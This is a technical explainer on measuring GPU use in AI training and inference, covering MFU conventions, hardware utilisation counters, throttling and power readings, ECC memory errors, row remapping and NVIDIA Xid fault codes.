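Two developers can run the same job at the same speed and report different MFUs because they count the arithmetic differently. The largest omission from the 6 × parameters rule is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same text. Attention takes more operations per token as the text gets longer, whereas 6 × parameters stays the same. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes attention and counts 57.9 billion operations per token for a model of 8 billion parameters on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The 6 × parameters rule gives 48.2 billion, so the paper's count produces an MFU a fifth higher at the same speed.

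Attention's share of the arithmetic depends on the model and its data. In *ForgeTrain* (2026), attention accounts for 26.5% of the arithmetic in a model of only 130 million parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves attention out of its count because it came to only about 2% in a training run that kept separate documents from attending to one another. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and its developers count only those. Counting all the parameters would overstate the arithmetic.

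The choice of peak matters just as much. An H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and Blackwell GPUs also support 4-bit arithmetic. *Format-Aware Fusion* divides by the 16-bit peak even for runs in 4-bit arithmetic, so its MFU could in principle exceed 100%. The paper explains that the result measures effective training throughput, not how busy the 4-bit circuits were.

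Even the correct peak figure may not match the throughput a chip can reach. *LLMQ* (2025) reports that a large matrix multiplication reached about 270 of the advertised 362 teraFLOP/s on an L40S, a cheaper data-centre GPU. The same kind of test reached up to 108% of the supposed peak on a consumer card, the 5060 Ti.

Developers also average over different periods. Beam's MFU was 21% at a steady pace but 18% when the average included the slow periods after restarts. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports medians that exclude time spent saving and testing the model. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) uses the highest rate observed for each configuration, which is sensible for comparing training software but would overstate the average of a months-long run.

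### Reported values

The 40% in the worked example is near the top of what developers have reported recently. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives 43% for a 7-billion-parameter model at 7,700 tokens per second per GPU, and 41% for a 32-billion-parameter model at 1,960. Calculating utilisation from the same speeds with the simple rule and the H100's peak gives about 33% and 38%. Attention presumably explains most of the difference. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for training Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s.

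Many jobs achieve much lower utilisation. *Mecellem Models* reports about 20% for a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 18.7% for one of 4 billion, both on H100s. Pedersen and colleagues at NVIDIA found that training on a group of the company's clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, well below the 35–50% they describe as healthy. A separate sample of 608 training jobs on H100s, each using between 8 and 5,888 GPUs, averaged 25.1%.

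Large jobs tend to lose more time to exchanging data between chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that throughput in one training project fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second, presumably per GPU, when the developers expanded from 16 servers to 60. The arithmetic per token was the same, so MFU would also have fallen by 22%. The developers later changed how they divided the model among the GPUs to recover the lost speed.

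A newer chip can do more useful arithmetic per second than an older one even at a lower MFU. Beam ran on B300 GPUs, for which its developers used a 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s. At 21% MFU, each GPU did about 470 teraFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, more than the H100 in the worked example did at 40%. Estimating the total compute behind a model from MFU therefore requires knowing the chip and the peak used as well as the percentage.

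### Checking MFU against a hardware counter

MFU depends on the developer's own figures for the model's size and speed, so Pedersen and colleagues propose an estimate that doesn't require them. They multiply tensor activity by the ratio of the current clock speed to the maximum, because a tensor core active in every cycle still does less work per second at a lower clock speed. In tests on single matrix multiplications, the estimate was generally within one to three percentage points of the true value.

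The two measures agreed less closely on real jobs. Across the 608 jobs, the counters gave almost the same average as the developers' MFU, 25.0%, but the two figures for a single job differed by about six percentage points on average. By investigating the largest disagreements, the researchers found errors in the training software. One job on 288 GPUs had a reported MFU of 54%, among the highest on the clusters, but the counters gave 26%. The software had calculated MFU as if part of the model used much larger matrices than it did. After a correction, the reported MFU fell to 18%.

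The counter-based estimate remained well above the corrected figure, partly because it includes arithmetic that MFU leaves out. GPUs multiply matrices in fixed-size blocks and fill any unused space with zeros, and the counter includes the work on those zeros. It also includes recomputation, which many developers use to save memory by discarding intermediate results in the forward pass and calculating them again in the backward pass. Another job in the study had an MFU of 26% and a counter reading of 34%, and the gap nearly closed once the researchers added recomputation to the MFU. They treat the 26% as a miscount, but MFU usually excludes recomputation, so the figure was a fair measure of progress through the training data. The 34% was a fair measure of how hard the GPUs worked.

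The counter is useful to an auditor because it doesn't depend on the developer's description of the model. If a developer overstated the model's size or speed, the counter would show less tensor core activity than those figures implied. But the reading still comes through the operator's software, and a program that only multiplied random matrices would also show high utilisation.

Engineers also can't tell from the estimate alone why it is low. On a 256-GPU robotics job at NVIDIA, the estimate was lower than engineers expected, so they ran a profiler for a few steps and found that somebody had left a debugging option on. The option made the GPUs wait for extra checks on the host processors, and turning it off raised the estimate by a factor of 2.5.

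### Inference needs other figures

Inference has no backward pass, so the factor of 6 falls to 2, as in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI hardware and software. MFU calculated this way is valid, but it is a poor guide to whether an inference service is running well.

A language model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, and the GPU reads the model's parameters from memory again for each token. A 16-bit parameter takes two bytes, and the GPU does two operations with it, so decoding a single request needs about one operation per byte. The H100 NVL can do about 214 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. When it decodes one request at a time, its arithmetic circuits spend nearly all their time waiting for memory.

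Siavashi and colleagues measured both phases on this chip with four models. The main matrix multiplications used 92% of the GPU's computing capacity in prefill but only 8% in decoding, when memory ran at 64% of its peak bandwidth. The 8% overstates the useful work because the H100's tensor cores process at least 64 rows at a time, and a single request in decoding fills only one. For one kernel, the counters showed 6.9% of the chip's capacity in use, but useful arithmetic took up only 0.11% of capacity. The researchers stress that better code for that kernel couldn't recover the difference, because memory bandwidth would still be the limit.

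Processing requests in batches raises utilisation because one reading of the parameters serves the whole batch. With a 14-billion-parameter model, going from one request to 32 raised SM utilisation from about 12% to 72% and produced tokens about four times as fast. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports a larger gain from replacing a program that handled requests one by one with a batching system. On one H100, throughput rose from 52.7 to 5,694.5 tokens per second, and MFU from 0.096% to 9.95%. The smallest model in the study had the highest token rate, but its MFU was only 3.28%, lower than that of slower models, because it does so little arithmetic for each token.

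Tokens per second, batch size and memory use are more useful than MFU for inference, though each needs context. An operator should report prompt tokens separately from generated ones, because a GPU can process a long prompt much faster than it can generate an answer of the same length. Many services also store results for prompts that users send repeatedly. If the operator counts those stored tokens, the rate includes work the GPU didn't do. Larger batches raise the total rate but can make each user wait longer, so the operator should also record response time.

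Memory limits the size of the batch because the GPU stores intermediate results for every token of every open request. For a 32-billion-parameter model in the same experiments, these results took up 256 kilobytes per token, or about 4 gigabytes for a request of 16,384 tokens. Once the model was loaded, the 94-gigabyte GPU had room for only four such requests. The serving software's count of open requests is a better guide than the GPU's "memory used" reading, which may not show how many requests are open because the software often reserves most of the memory when it starts. Siavashi and colleagues let the software use up to 92% of memory, and a GPU with that setting can look almost full before the first request arrives.

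### The cost of measuring

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, report no measurable slowdown from reading nine basic NVML counters once a second as input for a program that tries to recognise training. Sheinberg and colleagues read DCGM's finer counters ten times a second, which used about 0.9% of one host processor core and had a negligible effect on the GPUs. The larger burden was storage, at about 1.5 gigabytes per server per day.

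Kernel profilers add far more overhead. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a 2026 monitoring system that used NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Compute and added 1,200–5,300% to running time. At that rate, a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide*, the overhead depends on the number and type of measurements, and the profiler can collect only some of them in a single run of the kernel. Siavashi and colleagues therefore took none of their timings from profiled runs.

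DCGM's detailed counters and the profilers use the same hardware, so they conflict. NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM's collection while a profiler runs. The pause normally affects every GPU in the server, and leaves a gap in the log until somebody resumes collection. An auditor can't tell from the log alone whether somebody paused collection to profile a slow job or to avoid being recorded.

### Sampling and averaging errors

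NVML's utilisation figure covers a sample period of one-sixth of a second to one second, depending on the GPU. If software reads it every five seconds, as nvidia-smi does by default when set to repeat, at least four-fifths of the time goes unrecorded. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, the documentation for a cluster-management tool, gives a default interval of ten seconds, which leaves at least nine-tenths unrecorded. Over a long job with irregular activity, the errors mostly cancel out. But training repeats the same sequence of calculation and data exchange at every step, so if a step takes about as long as the interval between readings, the readings may keep falling in the same phase.

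DCGM avoids most of this problem by averaging its activity counters over the interval. It samples once a second by default and can sample as often as every tenth of a second. Some GPUs can't collect every counter at once, so DCGM alternates between groups of them and estimates the rest. At high sampling rates, this can produce zeros even when the GPU isn't idle. Pedersen and colleagues add that the tensor counter averages over 30 seconds at most, so reading it less often than that misses part of the activity.

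Even DCGM reports clock speed as an instantaneous reading. Pedersen and colleagues saw it vary between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz during one steady matrix multiplication on an H100. With readings every 30 seconds for 50 minutes, the resulting error in their utilisation estimate stayed within about 0.2 percentage points, but an estimate from a single reading could be much further off.

Averages across GPUs can hide more than averages over time. If seven GPUs in a server run at 100% and the eighth is idle, the server's average is 87.5%, which looks healthy. An operator who keeps only job-level averages to save storage cannot later identify the idle GPU.

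### Other makers' chips

AMD's standard utilisation figure has the same weakness as NVIDIA's. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) describes the output of both AMD's rocm-smi and NVIDIA's nvidia-smi as the share of time the GPU was running kernels. The two makers' more detailed counters don't correspond one to one. For example, AMD's *List of Available Metrics* lists a matrix-activity counter only among deprecated metrics that no platform supports. A company with both makers' GPUs should check what each counter measures before comparing their readings.

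For TPUs, *CCL-Bench* takes the number of operations from the profiler in XLA, Google's compiler for AI programs, instead of estimating it from the model's size. It then divides that number by the time the chips spent on those operations, whereas for GPUs it divides by the length of the whole training step. Any waiting between operations lowers the GPU's MFU but not the TPU's, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

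AWS's monitoring software for Trainium reports how much of the time each core was in use. This measure is closer to NVML's than to MFU, and it too can be high when training is slow.

MFU can be calculated for any maker's chip from the model's design, the token rate and the chip's peak performance. *ForgeTrain* does this for Huawei's Ascend chips with the same operation count as for the H100. The peak figure comes from the manufacturer, so the fairness of a comparison between makers depends on their data sheets.

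## Temperature, power and clock speed

Two GPUs of the same model can show the same utilisation all day and still do different amounts of work, because one runs at a lower clock speed. A GPU adjusts its clock speed to stay within temperature and power limits. Operators can therefore often use readings of temperature, power and clock speed to work out why one chip is slower than its neighbours.

### What the sensors read

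nvidia-smi prints the temperature of the GPU's core and, on supported models, of its memory. NVIDIA's manual lists no separate reading for the board or the surrounding air, so an operator who wants the air temperature needs the server's own sensors. Some GPUs also provide a "T.Limit" reading, which is the number of degrees left before the core reaches its maximum operating temperature. It counts down as the chip heats up. A T.Limit of 5 means that the chip is about to throttle, though somebody who mistook it for a temperature would think the chip was very cold.

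The fan-speed reading gives the fan's intended speed, so it still looks normal if something blocks the fan. Many data-centre GPUs have no fan of their own and rely on the server's fans.

nvidia-smi prints the latest power measurement for the whole GPU board and, on most recent models, an average over the past second. On modules that combine a GPU with a host processor, another reading covers both, so anyone logging power needs to record which reading they used. NVML also has a counter of total energy use. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter because one-second averages are too coarse to show short bursts of decoding.

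The SMs, the memory and the video circuits each have their own clock speed. The SM clock matters most for training, since it sets how fast the GPU can multiply matrices.

### How a chip slows itself down

The power that a chip uses for calculation depends on its voltage and clock speed:

$$P_{\text{active}} = \alpha V^2 f$$

Here *V* is the voltage, *f* is the clock speed, and *α* reflects how many of the chip's circuits are switching. A slower clock lets the chip run at a lower voltage, which saves more power than slowing the clock alone. If the voltage fell in proportion to the clock speed, a 10% cut in clock speed would reduce active power by 27%, because 0.9³ is about 0.73. The real saving is usually smaller, since the voltage may not fall that far.

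Every GPU has a power limit, 700 watts for the standard H100, and an administrator can lower it. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes how engineers chose a limit of 1,020 watts for GB200 GPUs. They ran a test model, sampled power every three seconds, and found that about 70% of the readings at that limit were within the rack's power budget. A GPU that slows down at its power limit may therefore be working as the operator intended.

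NVIDIA GPUs have several temperature thresholds. Above the maximum operating temperature, NVIDIA's software lowers the clock. At a separate slowdown threshold, the hardware can cut the clock to half or less. At the shutdown temperature, the GPU shuts down. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) gives a throttling point of about 85 °C for the V100, an older NVIDIA GPU. It also cites sustained temperatures of about 50–72 °C for air-cooled accelerators running AI workloads, so a healthy chip normally runs below its throttling point.

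### Telling a cooling fault from a power cap

NVIDIA's driver records why a GPU's clock is below its maximum. NVIDIA used to call these "throttle reasons" and now calls most of them "clocks event reasons". The table lists the main ones from NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons*, with where an engineer might look first for each.

| Reason | What it indicates | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Software power cap | The GPU would otherwise exceed its power limit | The limit, in case somebody set it too low |
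| Software thermal slowdown | The core or memory is above its maximum operating temperature | Cooling |
| Hardware thermal slowdown | The temperature is too high, and the clock is at half speed or less | Cooling, urgently |
| Hardware power brake | An outside signal, for example from the server's power supply, has cut the clock to half speed or less | Power supply |
| Hardware slowdown | Excess heat, a power brake or a sudden excess of power | The two more specific hardware reasons |
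| Sync boost | The GPU is in a group that runs at the speed of its slowest member | The other GPUs in the group |
| Application clocks setting | Somebody has set a particular clock speed | Settings |
| Board limit or reliability | A policy of that name is limiting the clock, with no further explanation from NVIDIA | The manufacturer's support staff |
| Idle | Nothing is running | The job |

Under an ordinary power cap, the power reading stays close to the limit and the temperature is still some way below its own limit. With a cooling fault, a thermal reason is active, the T.Limit reading is around zero or below, and power often falls below the limit because the clock has slowed. A GPU that is much hotter than others on the same job at the same power is probably getting less cooling.

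A mild cooling fault can also look like a power cap. A hot chip leaks more current, so it uses more power at the same clock speed and reaches its power limit sooner. The driver then records a power cap as the reason for the slowdown, even though better cooling would have let the chip run faster. Engineers should therefore check the temperature even when the driver reports a power cap.

These reasons apply only to the moment of the reading. For five of them, the driver also keeps a running total of time in microseconds. If the counter for software thermal slowdown rises by 360 million in an hour, the GPU spent 360 seconds, or a tenth of the hour, slowed by heat. The counter doesn't show how far the clock speed fell. AMD's *GPU violations* describes a similar record for AMD chips, with separate percentages for power and heat. A thermal figure of 50% on an MI300X means the chip spent half the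 sampling period at a reduced clock speed.

In *Power consumption of GPUs does not go above 100W*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user posted the log of a GPU with hardware slowdown active but hardware thermal slowdown inactive. Heat is therefore an unlikely cause, as is a sudden excess of power at 100 watts, so the power supply would be a sensible place to start. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (Go, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a power failure during experiments that made one server's GPUs more than four times slower and held up the entire training job.

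### One slow GPU in a thousand

Suppose that 1,000 GPUs train a model together, and each normally takes 1 second to calculate its share of a step. One GPU then slows to 90% of its normal speed, so its share takes 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11 seconds. The other 999 finish after 1 second and wait. The time for each step is

$$T_{\text{step}} = \max(t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_{1000}) + t_{\text{exchange}}$$

where each *t* is one GPU's calculation time and the last term is the time to exchange results. If the exchange takes almost no time, the whole job runs at 90% of its normal speed. The cluster has lost a tenth of one GPU's capacity, but the job has lost the work of 100 GPUs. The operator would do better to remove the slow GPU and divide its work among the other 999, which would restore about 99.9% of the original speed.

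The loss is a little smaller if the exchange takes longer, because a slow SM clock doesn't necessarily slow the network. With an exchange of 0.25 seconds, each step goes from 1.25 to 1.36 seconds, so the job runs about 8% slower.

Large jobs are also more likely to include a slow GPU. If one GPU in every 1,000 is slow at any given time, a job on eight GPUs has a 0.8% chance of including at least one, and a job on 1,000 GPUs has a 63% chance.

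NVML's utilisation figure is little help in finding one slow GPU among 1,000. The 999 GPUs waiting for it are usually running a communication kernel, which counts as activity, so all 1,000 can show nearly 100% utilisation. Clock speeds are more useful. An engineer can also find the slow GPU by using a profiler to see which one reaches the data exchange last.

### Temperature differences within a server

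In many air-cooled servers, air flows from front to back, so the front GPUs warm the air that reaches the rear ones. Go and colleagues measured the effect while training models of 30 to 175 billion parameters on 32 H200s, 64 H100s and 32 of AMD's MI250s. On the H200s, rear GPUs were up to 27% hotter than front ones, so if a front GPU were at 55 °C, a rear one could be at 70 °C. The rear GPUs also throttled more, but the published charts rescale throttling from 0 to 1 for each configuration, so they don't show how much speed each GPU lost.

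The researchers then gave the cooler GPUs a larger share of the model. With a 70-billion-parameter model, this raised efficiency by 4% and narrowed the temperature gap by 8%. With a 175-billion-parameter model, it narrowed the gap by 17% but reduced efficiency by 7%. The larger model's layers didn't divide as evenly between the groups of GPUs, so the cooler ones got too much extra work.

A hot GPU can also slow its cooler neighbours before they reach the end of a step. Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Lit Silicon*, studied two servers with eight AMD MI300X GPUs each. Many training programs exchange one set of results while calculating the next. The cooler GPUs finish their calculations early and start the exchange, but it can't finish until the hottest GPU joins. Meanwhile, the exchange competes with the cooler GPUs' next calculations for circuits and memory, which slows those GPUs until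 they no longer pull ahead.

Changing the power limits recovered some of the loss. Lower limits on the faster GPUs cut power by 4% with almost no loss of speed, and moving power from the faster GPUs to the slower ones raised speed by 3%. The largest gain in any test was 6%. These experiments are good evidence that uneven clock speeds waste time and power, but weaker evidence that heat made the clocks uneven. Kurzynski and colleagues base the claim about heat mainly on four GPUs whose rankings by temperature and by clock speed nearly matched, though the slowest was only the second hottest.

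*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on training the Llama 3 models, reports that throughput varied by 1–2% over the day. Meta attributed this to warmer air around midday.

### Air and liquid cooling

In *ClusterBench*, Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026) compared GPU temperature and speed on two clusters at a German university. They ran the same matrix multiplication on every GPU for at least ten minutes at a time and repeated the test over several months. Among 304 air-cooled A100s, speed varied by less than 5%, and hotter GPUs tended to be slower. Among 384 water-cooled H100s, nearly all of which stayed within two degrees of 53 °C, temperature had no visible relationship with speed. The H100s still throttled because they reached their power limit.

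Liquid cooling probably explains much of the difference, but the clusters also had different chips. Any effect of temperature is also hard to detect when nearly every GPU is at the same temperature. The correlation on the A100s doesn't prove that heat slowed them, because manufacturing differences make some chips leak more current, which makes them both run hotter and reach their power limit sooner. In the air-cooled cluster, Ujeniya and colleagues also found that one group of host processors ran about 10 °C hotter than another group of the same model but was slightly faster, and they couldn't explain why.

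The effect of throttling also depends on the workload. In a second test, limited by memory bandwidth, the GPUs didn't reach their power limit and speed varied by less than 0.05%. A GPU that is slow in training could therefore appear normal when it decodes a few requests at a time, since decoding speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth.

Liquid-cooled servers still need temperature monitoring. *HeatCache* (2026) describes small server rooms where each server has a sealed liquid loop. When a server runs under sustained load in a warm room, the liquid settles at a higher temperature, which leaves less margin before the GPUs throttle. Some operators keep these rooms warm to save energy on cooling.

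### Whether heat causes hardware failures

Heat can stop a GPU, which is designed to shut down when it gets too hot. It is much harder to establish whether ordinary operating temperatures also cause lasting damage. Go and colleagues write that sustained heat can speed up wear and make failures more likely, but they didn't test this.

*GreenDynaMix* (2026) recorded the temperature of a desktop RTX 4090 once a second for 160 seconds under several workloads. Language models heated it to 70–75 °C, while its temperature levelled off near 50 °C under a 3D game and an object-detection program. The paper put these temperatures into a formula for ageing and concluded that running language models ages the chip roughly four to six times faster. But the formula already assumes that heat speeds up ageing, and no GPU wore out in the experiment, so the result can't be evidence for that assumption.

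Records from a working cluster are better evidence, though they show only correlation. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) matches telemetry with repair tickets from more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance and finds that core and memory temperatures often shifted in the eight hours before a fault. It measures these shifts with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how much two sets of readings differ but not which set is hotter. One of the four fault types in the study is also "GPU Temperature High", which a change in temperature would be expected to precede.

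Even a clear rise in temperature before other faults could have several causes. Heat might have damaged the GPU, a part that was already failing might have produced the heat, or a heavier job might have caused both. The cause matters little for predicting failures, because an engineer can move a job off a GPU that behaves strangely without knowing why, but it matters a lot for deciding whether to pay for better cooling.

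An operator could test directly whether heat causes lasting damage by running a random half of its servers a few degrees warmer for a year and comparing how many GPUs needed replacing in each half. A cheaper test would compare failures in the front and rear positions of air-cooled servers, provided the operator had assigned GPUs to positions at random. None of these studies did either, so lasting damage from heat is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that heat reduces speed.

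### Power swings across a data centre

Because the GPUs in a training job calculate together and then wait together, the data centre's power draw rises and falls with every step. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates this swing using the difference between an H100's maximum power of 700 watts and its idle power of about 100 watts. With power supplies that are 90% efficient, the 600-watt difference becomes a swing of 667 watts per GPU, or 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs. The estimate is probably too high for most jobs, because a GPU that is exchanging data uses more power than an idle one.

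The power swings of individual GPUs hardly cancel out. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) finds in logs from 16 GPUs that their combined swing was 96–97% of the sum of their separate swings. The largest changes can come when a job starts, saves its progress or recovers from a fault. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts these changes at tens to hundreds of megawatts per second. Such swings can strain electrical equipment, and *EasyRider* (2026) notes that the grid disconnects unstable loads to protect itself.

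According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a year of measurements by the US utility Dominion contained an oscillation of about 0.4 hertz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds. People first mistook this for a problem with the grid's stability, but it came from a data centre's workload. Another oscillation, at about 14.7 hertz in an area with many data centres, came from backup power equipment. A regular oscillation on the grid is therefore not enough to identify a training run.

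Operators can smooth the swings, but some methods make the GPU's power reading a worse guide to useful work. The engineers who set the 1,020-watt limit also wrote a program that used up to 800 watts to fill the dips between calculations, and it removed the pulses completely. NVIDIA has a built-in feature that sets a minimum power level, such as 50%, which keeps a 1,000-watt module at or above 500 watts. The circuits behind this feature wear out with use, so nvidia-smi prints the percentage of their lifetime that remains. Both methods keep the power reading high while the GPU waits. *EasyRider* instead proposes a device in the rack that smooths the power drawn from the grid. The GPU's readings would still rise and fall, but a meter outside the rack would show only gradual changes.

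### How accurate the power readings are

Modern data-centre GPUs measure their power by passing the current through small resistors. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, some of them with an external meter. NVIDIA's documentation then listed the accuracy as within 5 watts, but the paper found that the error was usually up to about 5% of the reading, which is 35 watts for a GPU drawing 700. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's documentation now also gives 5%.

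The error in power readings is fairly constant for any one GPU, so comparing two programs on the same GPU is reliable. The error varies between GPUs, so a 3% difference in power between neighbouring GPUs may not be real. Over a large cluster, the errors should partly cancel out.

The timing of measurements can introduce a larger error. The A100's sensor averages power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. When Yang and colleagues ran a program that alternated between high and low power every 100 milliseconds, repeated estimates of its energy use had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays, so that the sensor measured different parts of the cycle, brought this below 5%. The H100's instantaneous reading also covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, but its default reading is an average over one second. The tests didn't include Blackwell GPUs.

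The readings also cover only the GPU board or module. An operator needs an external meter to measure the whole server's power use, including its fans and losses in the power supply.

Someone with access to the board can also falsify the readings without changing any software. Yang and colleagues describe how some computer enthusiasts bypass the resistors so that a GPU can draw more than its power limit. The bypass makes the reported power lower than the real power, and the GPU uses the same sensor to enforce the limit. An auditor who relies on power readings would therefore want to check them against an external meter, ideally one that the operator doesn't control.

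## Error counters and fault codes

A GPU slowed by heat or a power limit still produces correct results. But a memory fault can corrupt a GPU's data, and a link fault can cut the GPU off from the rest of the server. Operators learn of these faults from each GPU's error counters and from Xid codes, which are numbered messages that NVIDIA's driver writes to the host's system log.

### How error-correcting code works

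Radiation or a weak memory cell can flip a stored bit. Error-correcting code (ECC) protects against this by storing extra check bits with the data.

Memory hardware can protect four data bits, a, b, c and d, with three check bits. It sets the first check bit so that a, b, d and the check bit contain an even number of 1s. It sets the second in the same way for a, c and d, and the third for b, c and d. If c later flips, the second and third checks fail and the first passes. No other single flip produces that pattern, so the hardware can identify c and flip it back.

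If b and c both flip, the checks on "a, b, d" and "a, c, d" fail, just as they would if only a had flipped. The hardware would then flip a, which was correct. One more check bit prevents this by making the number of 1s across all eight bits even. One flip makes that number odd, but two flips leave it even. When a smaller check fails and the number is still even, the hardware reports an uncorrectable error, because the checks show that two bits are wrong but not which two. Three flips make the number odd again, so the hardware would record a corrected error and leave the data wrong.

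Server memory commonly uses this method with 8 check bits for every 64 data bits. NVIDIA's (2023) guide to GPU memory errors describes the same kind of protection for much of the GPU's on-chip memory. Other on-chip memory has only a parity bit, which reveals a single flip but not its position, so even a one-bit error there is uncorrectable. NVIDIA expects background radiation to cause a few such errors in healthy chips. Under its *RMA Policy*, customers can therefore return a GPU for these errors only after more than four distinct errors in one parity-protected bank (a section of memory), or more than two in a bank with ECC.

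HBM is harder to protect. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* (2022) explains that the wide connection between a GPU and its memory gives stronger error correction a high overhead, while errors of several bits are becoming relatively more common. Neutron-beam tests showed that bits that flipped together tended to be close to one another, and the paper uses that pattern to design better protection.

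### From a bad cell to a spare row

A corrected error needs no immediate action. NVIDIA's guide describes the longer sequence that follows an uncorrectable HBM error on the A100 and H100.

The driver stops the affected program to keep wrong data from spreading further, which NVIDIA calls containment. It logs code 94 if containment succeeded and code 95 if it failed. After successful containment, other programs on the GPU can continue. On the older Volta generation, an uncorrectable error affected every program on the GPU.

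The driver also marks the page (a block of memory) with the bad cell as unusable, so that no program receives it. It then records the bad row of cells in the InfoROM, a small permanent memory on the board, and logs code 63 if the write succeeds or code 64 if it fails. At the next GPU reset, the hardware replaces the bad row with a spare and the page becomes usable again. This replacement, called row remapping, lasts for the life of the GPU.

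The remapped-row count in nvidia-smi is the number of entries in the InfoROM, so it can include remappings that are still waiting for a reset. A separate "pending" flag identifies these. Meta's *row_remap*, a health check for GPU clusters, looks for both pending and failed remappings.

The total number of remapped rows is a poor guide to how close a GPU is to failing. Each bank can have up to eight rows with uncorrectable errors remapped to spares. NVIDIA considers remapping to have failed if a bank needs a ninth spare, if a remapped row fails again, or if the GPU has used all 512 remappings it supports. In one of NVIDIA's examples, 635 of a GPU's 640 banks have all eight spares left, three have seven, and two have one. Of the 17 remapped rows, 14 are in the last two banks, and two more uncorrectable errors in either could make the GPU eligible for replacement. The same number of remapped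 rows spread across 17 banks would be little cause for concern. Operators can tell these cases apart with nvidia-smi, which groups banks by how many spares they have left.

Some Blackwell GPUs can also replace a whole memory channel. According to NVIDIA's *RAS Repair*, a third uncorrectable error in the same bank triggers this repair if a spare channel is available. The driver logs code 160, and the repair takes effect after a reboot.

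A genuine GPU can fail attestation after a memory repair. In an advisory on Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA explains that technicians can disable a faulty HBM channel by permanently setting fuses on the chip, which changes the hashes in the GPU's signed report. Drivers before version 550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate. A verifier who sees a mismatch with an older driver should check for such a repair before suspecting tampering.

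### Errors on the links between chips

A GPU exchanges data with the host over PCI Express (PCIe) and with other GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link. Both links add a check code to the data and resend anything that arrives damaged, so a poor connection often slows transfers before it stops them. The nvidia-smi tool prints a count of PCIe resends and error counts for each NVLink connection. A rising count can reveal a bad connection while jobs are still running.

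A PCIe link can also fall back to a lower speed or use fewer of its data lanes. Lablup notes that this reduces bandwidth without producing an Xid code. An operator can detect this by using nvidia-smi to compare the link's current speed and width with their maximum values. The GPU should be busy during the check, since an idle GPU may slow its link to save power.

Xid codes miss a significant share of faults. Lablup reproduces a classification of failures at ByteDance in which PCIe slowdowns accounted for 6.6% and NVLink errors for only 1.7%. Network cards that the operating system could no longer detect accounted for another 5.7%, and faults in optical cables for 0.9%. The GPU driver doesn't control network cards or cables, so operators have to monitor them separately.

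NVLink errors produce fault codes, including 74 and, on newer GPUs, 144 to 150. The GPU named in the message may not be the faulty one. NVIDIA's *Xid Errors* explains that when one GPU fails, a healthy neighbour may report code 74 because the link between them went down. Extra numbers in the message can narrow down the cause. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide, *GPU Node Triage*, links some of these numbers to faulty hardware and others to a weak signal, in which case an engineer should check the connectors.

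The fault may also be between the GPU and the host. Codes 74 and 79 often result from errors involving retimers, chips that restore weak PCIe signals, according to Dell's *PowerEdge*, a support notice on servers whose GPUs disappear. The missing GPUs may return after a power cycle, and different ones may disappear next time, so replacing a missing GPU may not solve the problem.

### What the Xid codes mean

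An Xid message contains the error code and the GPU's address on the PCIe bus, and often the ID and name of the process involved. The name is often just "python", which reveals little about what the program is doing.

A code is a starting point for an investigation and often doesn't identify the cause. NVIDIA sorts possible causes into seven categories, including program bugs, driver errors, heat and faulty hardware. For code 13, a general error in the GPU's processing engine, it lists all seven as possible. The table lists some of the most useful codes.

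| Code | What happened | What the operator usually does |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | A program tried to use an invalid memory address | Restart the program and look for a bug |
| 43 | A program hit a software fault and had to stop, but the GPU is healthy | Restart the program and look for a bug |
| 48 | The GPU detected a memory error that it couldn't correct | Let other work finish, then reset the GPU |
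| 94 | An uncorrectable error affected one program, and containment succeeded | Restart that program, and reset the GPU when convenient |
| 95 | Containment failed, so the error may have affected several programs | Reset the GPU or reboot the server before restarting programs |
| 79 | The driver can't reach the GPU over PCIe ("fallen off the bus") | Take the server out of use, reboot it and investigate the hardware |
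| 119 | The GPU System Processor didn't answer the driver in time | Reset the GPU, and power-cycle the server if the fault persists |

NVIDIA's *Xid Errors* describes code 31 as typically a program bug, but the company's troubleshooting guide lists it as a suspected hardware problem and refers the operator to the vendor. The guide's wording matches a general row about hardware problems in *Xid Errors*, so the guide's entry is probably a copying mistake.

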